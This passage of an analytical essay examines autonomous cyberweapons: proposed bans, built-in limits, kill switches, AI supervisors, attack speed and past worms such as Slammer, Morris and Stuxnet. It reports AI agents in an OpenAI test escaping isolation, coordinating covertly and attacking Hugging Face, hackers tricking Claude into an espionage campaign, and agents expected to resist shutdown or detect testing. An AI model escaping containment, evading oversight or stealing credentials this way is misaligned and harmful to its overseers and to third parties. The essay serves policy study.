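The best reply is that somebody still chose to release the weapon. A commander who knows that he cannot predict what a weapon will do can be blamed for using it anyway. This reply works well for a simple worm, because anyone who releases one can foresee that it will spread, but less well for an AI agent that behaved properly in careful testing and then did something nobody expected. A ban would help in that case by making the release itself an offence, so a court would not have to establish what anyone had foreseen. The state might be responsible even if no individual was, but that is a separate legal question.

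### Who asks for a prohibition

Few people ask for an outright prohibition of self-propagating or unpredictable cyberweapons. In *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee*, Wareham (2015), coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the campaign sought a pre-emptive ban on weapons that would select and attack targets without further human intervention. Taken literally, this includes malware. But Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, saw no comparable movement against cyberweapons in 2016, although he thought they could do far more damage than killer robots. Undark quotes him asking, "Where is the 'Ban Killer Apps' NGO advocacy campaign?"

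The lack of a campaign may owe more to how governments have organised the subject than to the merits of a ban. Vignard notes that campaigners and outside experts took part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The UN's cyber talks were limited to 15 to 25 states and closed to observers. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, says the group left out cyberweapons because any policy on autonomy was going to be hard enough to get through the bureaucracy.

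The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comes closer to a prohibition. Its *Eight rules for "civilian hackers" during war*, first published in 2023, forbid malware that spreads automatically and damages military and civilian objects indiscriminately. A worm that spreads widely but damages only a military target is therefore outside the wording. The ICRC says the rules restate existing law. A two-minute video, *8 key rules for hackers* (2025), shortens the malware rule to "Don't unleash malware you can't control." That would cover many more worms, but it is probably a simplification for a general audience, not a new legal position.

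The broadest demand comes from AI scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) at a meeting in Beijing. The signatories, who include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, propose that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The statement makes no exception for armed forces, so it would rule out the agent that Dubber and Lazar describe. It would not affect even a highly destructive worm if the worm used no AI.

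Later initiatives are more cautious. Since September 2025, more than 300 prominent figures have signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. One of its examples is a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the organisers say they do not endorse any specific red line. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) includes offensive cyber capabilities among seven areas where experts discussed such limits but did not fully agree on what the limits should be.

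Even people who find these weapons alarming often stop short of calling for a complete ban. *War Crimes from Cyber-Weapons*, an article in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, argues that cyberattacks can spread so easily that they are almost as uncontrollable as biological weapons. States have banned biological weapons, but the article's remedies for cyberattacks are more precise targeting, attacks that the attacker can reverse, and punishment for war crimes. In 2012, the security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote in *Cyberwar Treaties* that a total ban was a good goal but "almost certainly unachievable". He thought states were more likely to outlaw unaimed or broadly targeted weapons and require the others to self-destruct when hostilities end.

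## The case for allowing them under limits

Schneier's fallback would limit autonomous cyberweapons rather than ban them, by requiring that they be aimed and that they destroy themselves when hostilities end. People who take this middle position assume that states will use software that acts alone, and try to narrow its use. Some would restrict where the software may act without a person. Others would require its programmers to build limits into the code, or would restrict who can approve its release and what it can attack.

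### Limits by purpose

A state could let software act alone in defence and require a human decision for everything else. The Pentagon officials Bradford Tousley and Robert Work both described a similar rule to Scharre, but only Work counted an automatic counterattack as defence.

The danger depends on whose computer the software changes, not on whether its purpose is defensive. In Work's own example of the crashed aircraft, the purpose is defensive throughout. Work proposed consulting scientists, ethicists and lawyers about this risk, but a lawyer who gives advice beforehand cannot know whose computer an attacker will hide behind. A rule that prevents the crash has to let software act alone only inside its owner's network and require a person to decide about anything outside it.

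This would not rule out all automation on other people's computers. When the FBI took down Coreflood, a network of infected machines, it redirected them to its own servers, which automatically sent the malware a command to stop. Scharre treats this as software carrying out a decision that people had made. Automatic hacking back is different because it also automates the decision to counterattack.

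There is a good argument for treating hacking back more strictly than a planned attack. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law*, states generally know the expected effects of an offensive operation in advance and can design the software to stay within the law. Software that hacks back into another country would have to make complex legal and factual judgements by itself. A rule that permits autonomy for defence but not for attack may therefore allow the use that is harder to keep within the law.

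Even software that runs only on its owner's systems can affect outsiders. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) works through a stylised case of an electricity grid. Defensive software detects what look like malicious commands to the relays that protect the equipment. Within milliseconds it isolates part of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside sources and sets up decoys. All of this happens on the utility's own systems, but the blocking and rerouting may disrupt a connected operator, possibly in another country, before anyone at either company knows.

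They propose giving the software a fixed set of permitted actions. It could isolate a segment of the network but could not change the relays' settings or switch physical equipment without human approval. They also want thresholds at which a person must step in, records that investigators can use afterwards, and arrangements between neighbouring countries. They acknowledge that fully autonomous defence of this kind remains largely conceptual.

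Traps also blur the boundary. David Brumley's team, which built Mayhem, experimented with hiding an exploit inside a working software patch. The exploit targeted a common tool that hackers use to study patches. "Anyone who tries to analyze [the patch] gets exploited," Brumley told Scharre. The damage occurs only when an outsider examines the patch, and it occurs on the outsider's computer. That outsider could be an enemy or a researcher checking that the patch is safe.

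Allowing autonomous cyberweapons only on their operator's own network answers the argument from speed, since defenders keep their fast responses. But for a state that wants to sabotage an air-gapped plant, this rule amounts to a prohibition, so it doesn't address the argument from reach. People persuaded by that argument need limits that are built into the weapon and apply wherever it spreads.

### Limits built into the weapon

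To contain the programs competing in its Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA ran the contest on an air-gapped network and created a special operating system for it. If a program had reached the internet, someone would have had to re-engineer it before it could look for flaws in an ordinary Windows or Linux machine. A weapon has to work on its target's real computers, so it cannot be this harmless, but its makers can limit what it does there. Stuxnet's makers, for example, had it check for its target, capped its spread and set an end date.

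A target check, like the one in Stuxnet, lets the payload run only on a machine that matches a stored description. The check is meant to limit the damage, but the code still spreads to machines that don't match. If another factory has the same equipment set up in the same way, it will also match the description, and the weapon will attack it too.

A cap on how many machines each copy can infect is meant to keep the total small. Each copy of Stuxnet could spread by USB stick to only three others, but the worm still infected more than 100,000 computers. The total can grow large because every new copy gets its own allowance. If each copy infects three machines, the first infects 3, those infect 9, and after ten rounds the total is 88,572. To limit the total, each copy also has to record how many generations separate it from the original and stop spreading at a set number. With three infections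 per copy and four generations, one release can reach at most 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 further machines. This limit also makes the weapon more likely to miss its target.

An expiry date is meant to ensure that the weapon does not outlast its mission. Stuxnet's makers set it to erase all copies of itself on 24 June 2012. Such a date relies on the infected computer's clock, which may be wrong. The owner also has to guess how long the mission or the war will last. And an expiry date does not undo damage the weapon has already caused.

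A tester can read fixed rules like these in the code before release. This check is less reassuring for an AI agent, which may reach its goal in a way that whoever wrote the rules never considered. In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Ee, Rosen and colleagues (2026) suggest sending a supervisor along with the agent. Their report covers HACCAs, AI systems that could run a whole cyber campaign for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. They think such systems might be feasible by about 2028 to 2030.

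Their supervisor is a second AI system that checks the agent for signs of tampering or strange behaviour. It tests the agent periodically, since an unexplained change in performance could mean that an enemy has sabotaged it. It also compares the agent's code and data with cryptographic fingerprints taken earlier, and watches the agent's memory, where an enemy could plant false information or the agent's goals could gradually widen. If something looks wrong, the supervisor can make the agent self-destruct, and Ee and colleagues want it to err on the side of doing so.

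The supervisor should run on separate model weights and share no memory with the agent, so that an enemy has to break into both. It should also be simpler and have fewer tools, to give an enemy fewer ways in. Ee and colleagues say that none of this provides a robust guarantee. Similar arrangements for AI systems in a laboratory can refer doubtful cases to a person, which is impossible when a weapon is out of contact. The supervisor also has to restrain an agent that specialises in defeating security software.

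### Why a stop command can fail

A kill switch is meant to let people end an operation that the other limits have failed to contain. Scharre objects that the switch can contain bugs and that a weapon out of communication never receives the order to stop, and both objections apply to any malware. A further problem is that outsiders may be able to give the order, as the FBI did with Coreflood. That was a good result because Coreflood belonged to criminals, but a state's enemy would want to stop the state's weapon in the same way.

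The state can protect the stop command with a cryptographic key so that nobody else can issue it. But the key is then worth stealing, and if the same channel also carries new targets, a thief might be able to redirect the weapon as well as stop it. If the state loses the key, nobody can stop the weapon.

An AI agent might also resist being shut down. Ee and colleagues expect a HACCA to treat a simple written shutdown instruction as an obstacle, because its makers will have built it to evade shutdown by defenders. They suggest a hidden trigger known only to the state that deploys it, modelled on the backdoor hidden in XZ Utils, a widely used piece of open-source software. That backdoor responded only to a particular key. The state would have to get the trigger to the agent without revealing who sent it. It would also have to remove any mention of the mechanism from the agent's training data,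 in case the agent learned to recognise and disable it.

The owner's interests conflict with everyone else's. The owner wants a weapon that resists every attempt to confuse or disable it except the owner's own. Ee and colleagues call this "selective robustness", and admit that making agents harder to hijack also weakens the tools defenders might use against one that has escaped. If the owner's kill switch then fails, the victims face a weapon built to resist their attempts to stop it. A kill switch that outsiders could use would be safer for the public, but no military would want it.

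### Limits on approval and targets

Ee and colleagues doubt that technical safeguards are enough for a system built to overcome security measures, so they add rules for the people who use it. They expect a general prohibition to fail in the near term, partly because governments see legitimate uses for HACCAs, such as long-running espionage and campaigns against illicit weapons programmes. But they think that if a state cannot meet their standards, the danger of losing control probably makes using a HACCA in high-risk operations unjustifiable.

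They suggest that a president or minister should approve each high-risk offensive operation, as already happens with covert action in many countries. Approval would require a written risk assessment showing that the safeguards work and the operation is lawful. Legislative committees would receive classified briefings and annual reports, and could withhold money. Agencies would need formal channels for reporting strange behaviour by an agent, and protection for staff who use them.

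The risk assessment could take the form of an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe, which the aerospace and nuclear industries already use. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a particular harm or that the controls around it would prevent the harm. The first argument will be hard to make for a weapon built to break into networks and cause damage. The second depends on tests, and Ee and colleagues warn that AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested. They propose testing in isolated copies of realistic networks. This may help, but a minister would still be relying on the agent to behave the same way in the field.

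Past practice suggests that requiring high-level approval restrains states when officials are honest about what they don't know. In the Center for Public Integrity's *Twilight of the Human Hacker*, Edward Cardon, a general who had commanded the US Army's cyber forces, recalls that when he presented plans with many unknowns, the answer was usually no. He says only a handful of offensive operations were approved under President Obama, because officials feared the political repercussions. Cardon thought IKE, a program that sorted operations by risk, could change this by giving him more confidence. Better estimates might improve such decisions, but estimates that only look precise could lead officials to approve risky operations they would once have rejected.

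The proposed limits on targets vary in strength. In their section on global governance, Ee and colleagues say that states should at least promise not to use autonomous agents against critical infrastructure or civilian targets, including hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems. Elsewhere they ask for a new promise only about nuclear command, where an enemy might mistake an intrusion for the start of a nuclear strike. For the other targets, states would affirm that existing norms already apply to autonomous agents. The summary in Just Security also contains this weaker version. The UN norms on infrastructure are not legally binding, so affirming them would leave a state about as free as it is now.

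Promises about targets also cover only the systems a state intends to attack. A second article in Just Security warns that if a government lost control of an agent with orders to attack real targets, the agent could damage other systems, provoke a military response or interfere with the government's other cyber operations. Ee and colleagues therefore want states to agree in advance on how to report a misbehaving agent and how to disrupt it together. They also suggest that states consider strict liability, which would make a state liable for damage from a high-risk operation even if it could not have foreseen that damage. This would at least give states a reason to consider the risk to systems beyond the intended target.

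In *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS also ask governments for clear lines of responsibility. According to IAPS's notice of the essay, *In Foreign Affairs*, they also want new international norms and a recovery of lost institutional capacity. Their essay gives a reason to doubt that limits would last. Attackers used to weigh the value of staying inside a network against the risk of exposure, and this restrained even aggressive countries. Rosen and Kraprayoon think this restraint may be weakening, and that operators will be tempted to give agents more independence as the agents become more reliable. Ministers who at first approve each operation personally may also begin to delegate that approval to deputies.

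### One operation under all the limits

Suppose a state wants to stop a hostile country's factory from making rocket motors. The factory's control network is air-gapped, but contractors bring in laptops to service the machines. The state builds an AI agent that spreads by USB stick, maps the factory's network and works out how to wreck the mixing equipment.

The own-network rule forbids this operation. Work's exception does not apply, because the factory is not attacking anyone's computers. Officials could argue that destroying rockets before an enemy fires them is defence, but then the rule would permit almost any attack on an arms factory. So the operation goes ahead only if the state has rejected limits based on purpose or interpreted them loosely.

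The programmers then add their own limits. The payload will run only on a particular model of controller with the factory's settings. Each copy can infect three machines, spreading stops after four generations, and every copy expires after 90 days. A supervisor watches for tampering, and a secret key can stop any copy that receives it. The minister reads the risk assessment and approves the attack. The factory also passes the test for targets, because it makes only weapons and has no connection with nuclear command.

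On the twentieth day, the two countries agree to a ceasefire. The minister withdraws approval, but no contractor is due for a month, so the stop command cannot reach the agent behind the air gap. The supervisor detects no fault, because the agent is working as its makers intended. On the thirtieth day, the agent wrecks the mixing equipment. The accident also shuts down the factory's boiler, which heats a nearby housing estate. The target check could not prevent this, since the payload ran on the right machine. By then a contractor has carried an infected laptop home, where a criminal finds the agent and removes the expiry date and the cap on spread.

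Ee and colleagues suggest a rule that would have stopped the attack. They say agencies might require a human on the loop at all times, with an immediate override, whenever a HACCA is meant to destroy physical systems. But they also expect HACCAs to work without lasting contact with their operators, because contact makes them easier to detect. Together, these statements mean that a state should not send such an agent to destroy machinery behind an air gap, although the argument for autonomy is strongest there.

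The state could instead let the agent enter and survey the factory alone but forbid it to destroy anything without a new order, which a contractor's laptop would have to carry in. The ceasefire would then be much less dangerous, because a lost message would leave the machinery running. If the laptop also carried the survey results out, the minister might learn about the boiler in time. Requiring a new order would slow the attack and give the factory longer to discover the agent, and it would not help with the copy on the criminal's computer.

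Programmers could make a conventional worm wait for an order to attack by encrypting its payload and sending the key only with the order. An agent that can write its own attack code might not need the payload, so withholding the key might not stop it.

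## How fast cyber operations run and where a human can still decide

A rule that requires a person to approve an attack works only if there is time for that person to decide. Some steps in a cyber operation happen faster than people can follow, which is why supporters of autonomous weapons say there often isn't time, but other steps are slow enough. A worm can copy itself to a new machine in seconds, and a filter can block its traffic just as fast. An intruder usually needs minutes or hours to move through a network and take over the machines that matter. Preparing an attack, getting access and waiting for the right moment can take weeks or months.

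### Seconds: the spread of a worm

The SQL Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, about half past midnight in New York. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured its growth, partly from traffic to an unused network. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. The researchers saw 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour and regard that as a minimum. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines.

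Slammer spread fast because it was small enough to fit into one network packet, which let each copy send itself to random addresses without waiting for a reply. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to wait for a reply from each machine it tried to infect, and the number of infected machines doubled only about every 37 minutes.

Moore and colleagues compare both worms with the logistic model, which describes growth in a limited population. Its usual form is a single equation:

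di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here t is time, i is the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and di/dt is the speed at which that fraction grows. The infection rate, β, is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per second while nearly all the others are still uninfected. The factor (1 − i) is the fraction still uninfected. It slows growth as the worm spreads, because more of the copies' attempts reach machines that are already infected.

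At the start i is close to 0, so (1 − i) is close to 1 and the worm grows exponentially. The doubling time is then the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by β. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives a β of about 0.082 per second, or roughly five new infections a minute from each infected machine. (The study puts the initial rate at about 7 per minute, which matches the number of doublings in a minute and is not β as defined here.)

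Sixteen doublings turn one infected machine into 65,536, not far short of the number the researchers saw. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, that takes 2 minutes and 16 seconds. The full equation, starting with one infected machine among 75,000, gives half of them infected after about 2 minutes and 18 seconds and 90 per cent after about 2 minutes and 45 seconds. The real worm took longer because its copies filled up the networks they were using, and its growth slowed after about three minutes.

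Suppose that an on-call engineer answers the phone within five minutes, takes ten to work out what is happening and spends fifteen briefing a manager, who decides at once. That would be a very good response after midnight on a Saturday, but it would take 30 minutes, and Slammer had infected nearly every machine it could within ten. Many network operators started blocking its traffic within an hour. Moore and colleagues found that this relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, and concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

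Slammer was also easy to block, because its traffic was simple to recognise and used a channel that few essential services needed. Moore and colleagues warn that if the worm had used the channels that carry web pages, blocking them could have done more harm than the worm itself. In that case, someone would have had to decide in advance how much legitimate traffic an automatic filter could cut off.

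A worm can spread too fast for its owner to stop it, just as it can for defenders. If the number of infected machines doubles every T minutes and the owner needs D minutes to notice a mistake and order a stop, the number grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) during that delay, unless the worm runs out of machines to infect first. With Code Red's doubling time, a 30-minute delay means about 1.75 times as many infected machines. With Slammer's, 30 minutes is more than 200 doublings, so the worm would finish spreading long before the owner ordered it to stop.

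A worm's speed is partly its author's choice. Moore and colleagues expect any worm like Slammer to spread as fast as the networks allow unless its author deliberately limits it. A state could therefore build a worm slow enough to supervise, if the worm reports back and accepts orders. A slower worm would also give defenders more time, so a state that fears discovery has a reason not to build one.

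### Minutes to hours: moving through a network

An attacker inside a network has to find out what is there and choose each move based on what it has found. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge tested whether software could make such choices without help. In the final in August 2016, seven programs defended their own software and attacked one another's, and their makers could not intervene. Each program had to decide whether to repair a flaw, since it could lose points because installing the repair took the software offline for a while and might slow it down afterwards.

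The programs could decide this alone because DARPA's scoring rules had put a value on every outcome. A state at war has no such rules. It would have to decide in advance how much military advantage justifies cutting power to a hospital, and its ministers may disagree. The contest shows that software can choose quickly between options whose values people have already set, at least in a simplified setting. The winner, Mayhem, then came last against teams of human hackers.

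Nine years later, attackers used AI on real networks and kept people in charge of the main decisions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected that September. Hackers used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. They tricked Claude into treating the work as defensive testing for legitimate security firms. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attacks, calls a link with China likely.

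Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. It mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. At its peak it carried out several operations a second.

People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to a break-in, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final selection of data to steal. In one example from Anthropic, a break-in, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the theft of a database, the AI worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

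Even if the slowest review were paired with the fastest AI work, human review would take only a seventh of the total time in either example. These attackers evidently had time to ask for approval. But the figures cover only time spent working, and an AI that finishes at three in the morning may wait hours for someone to wake up. A spy can usually wait that long, but an attacker whom the defenders have just noticed may not be able to.

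The approvals also covered less than they might seem to. In the break-in example, the AI tested its exploit against the victim's systems before anyone approved using it to get in. A person who spends a few minutes on a summary of several hours' work also depends heavily on the summary. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work, so human review was useful to the attackers themselves, who had to check its claims.

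All of these figures come from Anthropic, which could see only how the hackers used its own product. It inferred the AI's share of the work from the pace and volume of requests. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that critics in the security field were sceptical. But even if the AI's share was much lower, the attackers would still have automated a lot of work and kept the approval decisions for themselves.

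### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company that no person had chosen as a target. The agents were part of an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another. According to its technical report on the incident, an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the agents' actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller part.

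Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible. Agents working on them looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

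The dates in OpenAI's report show how fast the agents moved compared with the people who could have stopped them. All times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network, which set off an alert | On-call staff investigated and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared software store, which they had already taken over | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it; the tests resumed on 7 July |
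| 8 July | Reached the internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not intervene |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine | OpenAI did not intervene |
| Early on 12 July | Gained administrator-level access in several groups of Hugging Face machines | OpenAI did not intervene |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Set off an alert through activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
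| 20 July | | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack |

The agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single machine to administrator-level access in several clusters. This is fast, but hundreds of times longer than the two or three minutes in which Slammer could have spread. There was also an earlier chance to intervene, because the agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 on 11 July, more than eleven hours before they ran a command there. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

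OpenAI took much longer, identifying its own agents as the likely attackers nine days after their first command on Hugging Face's machines, and only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. The alert of 19 July came from outside Hugging Face's network, and staff began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In that time the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's systems, including passwords and keys, and took control of an underlying machine. One agent completed its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

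Speed explains part of that last delay but very little of the other nine days. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a person looked at an alert, understood that AI agents had caused it and let them carry on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response, and says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

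Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because the attack began in later tests and the agents used a different flaw to get out. But stopping the test would have given staff a reason to read the messages before running more. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its investigation, but METR did not examine the investigation.

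Intruders also spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, the company says it detected the attack "earlier this week". It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. This suggests that some of the delay came from alerts being slow to reach somebody, which a company can fix while leaving the decision to people.

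Automation also helped people catch up. Hugging Face used AI to pick out the attack from ordinary activity on its network, and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days.

OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on its own computers. If they had copied themselves to other people's machines, shutting down the tests would not have been enough. The attack had already weakened considerably before OpenAI stopped the agents, though no one had decided to end it. METR found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but does not know why so many ended then.

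### Weeks to months: preparation and timing

Slammer spread in minutes, but its author had months to think about it. In July 2002, researchers discovered the flaw that Slammer exploited, and the worm appeared about six months later. Microsoft had a patch ready before the flaw was announced, so the owners of vulnerable machines had the same six months to install it.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, considers two claims from a collection by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. The first is that cyber conflict is fast at the tactical level, which covers single actions such as scanning a network. The second is that it is slower at the operational and strategic levels, where people combine those actions into a campaign and decide its purpose.

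Lohn doubts that AI will make the fast actions much faster. A network scan is already quick, large AI models are slow by the standards of computers, and an attacker who moves too fast may set off an alarm. AI should save more time on slow technical work, such as finding flaws and working out from compiled code how a program works. Some of the months of preparation may therefore shrink to days.

The higher levels are slow for a different reason. Several people may have a say in an operation, and someone has to find out what they want, because they may disagree or may not have said. Lohn, who calls his assessments preliminary, thinks this will keep operations slow for as long as people try to stay in control, and that the pace depends mainly on how bold a state is and how much it is willing to delegate. He adds that fear of a rival delegating to AI may speed up these decisions more than any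 improvement in the technology.

The attack on Hugging Face supports his explanation. The agents needed no one's approval, and they went from reaching the internet to running commands inside another company in about three days. They also organised themselves. METR describes one agent that sent hundreds of assignments to others, many of which passed on parts of the work. So the operational level can be fast when no person takes part in it. However, the agents had the simple aim of passing a test, and they did not have to consider whether an ally would object or whether a ceasefire was near.

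A state does have to ask such questions, and it usually has time. A weapon already in place may be able to do its damage in seconds, but its owner can decide whether to use it at any point in the weeks before. The argument from speed is therefore weakest for this decision. A state might still hand the decision to software because it fears losing contact with the weapon or being attacked first, but neither reason has much to do with the speed of computers.

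### Which decisions people can still make

The time available and the existence of a working command channel together determine when a person can decide.

| Decision | When a person can make it |
|---|---|
| Whether to release the weapon, and against what kind of target | Before release |
| How fast and how far a worm spreads | Before release; afterwards only if it spreads slowly and accepts orders |
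| Whether a fast worm infects a particular machine | Not at all, except through rules written beforehand |
| Whether to block suspicious traffic | Beforehand, by setting a rule; a person can lift the block later |
| Whether to break in, use stolen passwords or take data | During the operation, if there is a command channel |
| Whether to destroy something | During the operation, if there is a command channel; otherwise before release |
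| Whether to hack back | During the conflict, after finding out who is responsible |

A person cannot approve every action at this scale. Spending ten seconds on each of the 17,000 events that Hugging Face recorded would take about 47 hours without a break. Approving only the few steps that change what an operation can do is much easier, as the hackers in the 2025 campaign showed. A military that copied them would need to require approval earlier, before the software sends its first exploit to the victim, and give the reviewer enough time to check more than a summary.

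Defenders have less need for approval at each step, because a mistaken block on their own network is usually easy to reverse. Lohn points out that a company can authorize its staff or software in advance to respond to an attack. The company must decide beforehand which services the software may interrupt and for how long. Wiping a machine may also need permission, because the owner might permanently lose data.

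Speed does the most harm when a victim hacks back. On 16 July, days after the attack, Hugging Face still did not know which AI model had attacked it. Some of the agents worked through a computer rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and passed orders and results through public websites. A program that immediately attacked the apparent source might have hit that customer. The two companies established the connection only when they compared the stolen passwords and keys each had found. A faster counterattack would not have helped Hugging Face learn who was responsible.

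For a weapon behind an air gap, the lack of a communication channel limits human control more than speed does. In the rocket-motor example, the minister had ten days to stop the attack but no way to send the weapon the order.

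## Whether past worms stayed within their limits

Past worms are the best evidence of whether a weapon's built-in limits hold once its owner can no longer control it. Arguments about these worms often confuse whether the code spread beyond its target with whether it harmed the other machines it reached. A worm can spread far beyond its target and damage almost nothing, while one that reaches only a few unintended machines can still wreck them all.

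### Two worms whose makers meant no damage

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988. It had no particular target and could infect two makes of computer running versions of the Unix operating system. In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) studied three reverse-engineered copies of the code and judged that the worm was not meant to do harm, provided that only one version existed. It wrote no files except to install itself, and it sent nothing out of an infected system except copies of itself.

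Morris tried to stop copies from accumulating on the same machine. A new copy tried to connect to a fixed port on its own computer, where any earlier copy would be listening. If one answered, the program picked one of the two at random to quit. But the losing copy went on guessing passwords before it quit, and more copies could arrive in the meantime. One copy in seven also skipped the check and never quit.

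Morris made this exception on purpose. According to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, he feared that administrators would block the worm by programming their machines to report falsely that they already had a copy. The exception defeated that defence, but it also left no limit on the number of copies on a machine. Even if every other copy had quit immediately, a machine the worm entered 70 times would have had about ten permanent copies. Spafford found that some computers became so overloaded that they stopped working.

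Morris then tried to stop the worm. According to Case Briefs Co's *State v. Morri*, a summary of the court case, he sent an anonymous message from Harvard explaining how to kill it. The worm had clogged the network so badly that the message did not get through. Some administrators had also disconnected their machines for safety, which Spafford says slowed the spread of the fixes that programmers at Berkeley were publishing.

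The usual estimate that the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers is poorly supported. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, says the figure reportedly came from applying an estimated 10 per cent infection rate among MIT's machines to the whole internet, which had about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number at 1,000 to 3,000 and the losses at $100,000 to $10 million.

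GAO found no lasting damage, but the worm used up its victims' computing and staff time. Experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have erased files. The harm stayed fairly small because Morris had not written a destructive payload, but his one real control on copying failed. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld his conviction without requiring proof that he had meant to cause damage.

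Researchers at Xerox built worms to do useful work around 1980, and Spafford mentions that some of them "did 'get away'" during tests. Welchia, which appeared in August 2003, was also meant to be helpful. Its unknown author wanted to clean up after Blaster, a worm that had begun attacking Windows computers a few days earlier. Welchia entered through the flaw Blaster used, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. The author also programmed it to remove itself in 2004, and left a note in the code saying so.

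To find new machines, each copy of Welchia sent out a stream of small messages to see which addresses would answer, and this traffic could clog a network with many infected computers. The worm disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Its expiry date was several months away, too late to prevent congestion that began in the first days.

Welchia's payload did roughly what its author intended, but the worm still did harm by clogging networks. SQL Slammer also clogged networks, though it carried no destructive payload. A maker who wants to spare bystanders therefore has to limit how the worm spreads as well as what its payload does, because spreading alone can disrupt a crowded network.

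### Stuxnet's strict target check and loose limits on spread

Stuxnet's makers put much more effort into controlling harm. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, a technical analysis from February 2011, the worm looked for a particular model of Siemens controller. It then checked for frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, and altered the controller only if it found at least 33 of them from two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish. The code monitored the motors for about 13 days before starting the sabotage. It was designed for motors running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, far above the 50 or 60 hertz of mains electricity.

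Stuxnet's makers controlled its spread much less tightly. The worm deleted its files from an infected USB drive once the drive had passed it to three computers, but this cap applied to each drive, and a single copy could infect any number of drives. The cap also didn't limit the several ways in which Stuxnet spread across local networks. The end date of 24 June 2012 was a weak limit too. The check that Symantec found only made the worm exit and stop infecting anything new, although some accounts say the worm would erase itself on that day. By then it had been public knowledge for two years.

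By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. Some 60 per cent were in Iran, which leaves around 40,000 elsewhere. The count omits machines without an internet connection, because Symantec could detect only computers that contacted the worm's servers. Iran also seems to have blocked these contacts from August, so its true share may have been higher.

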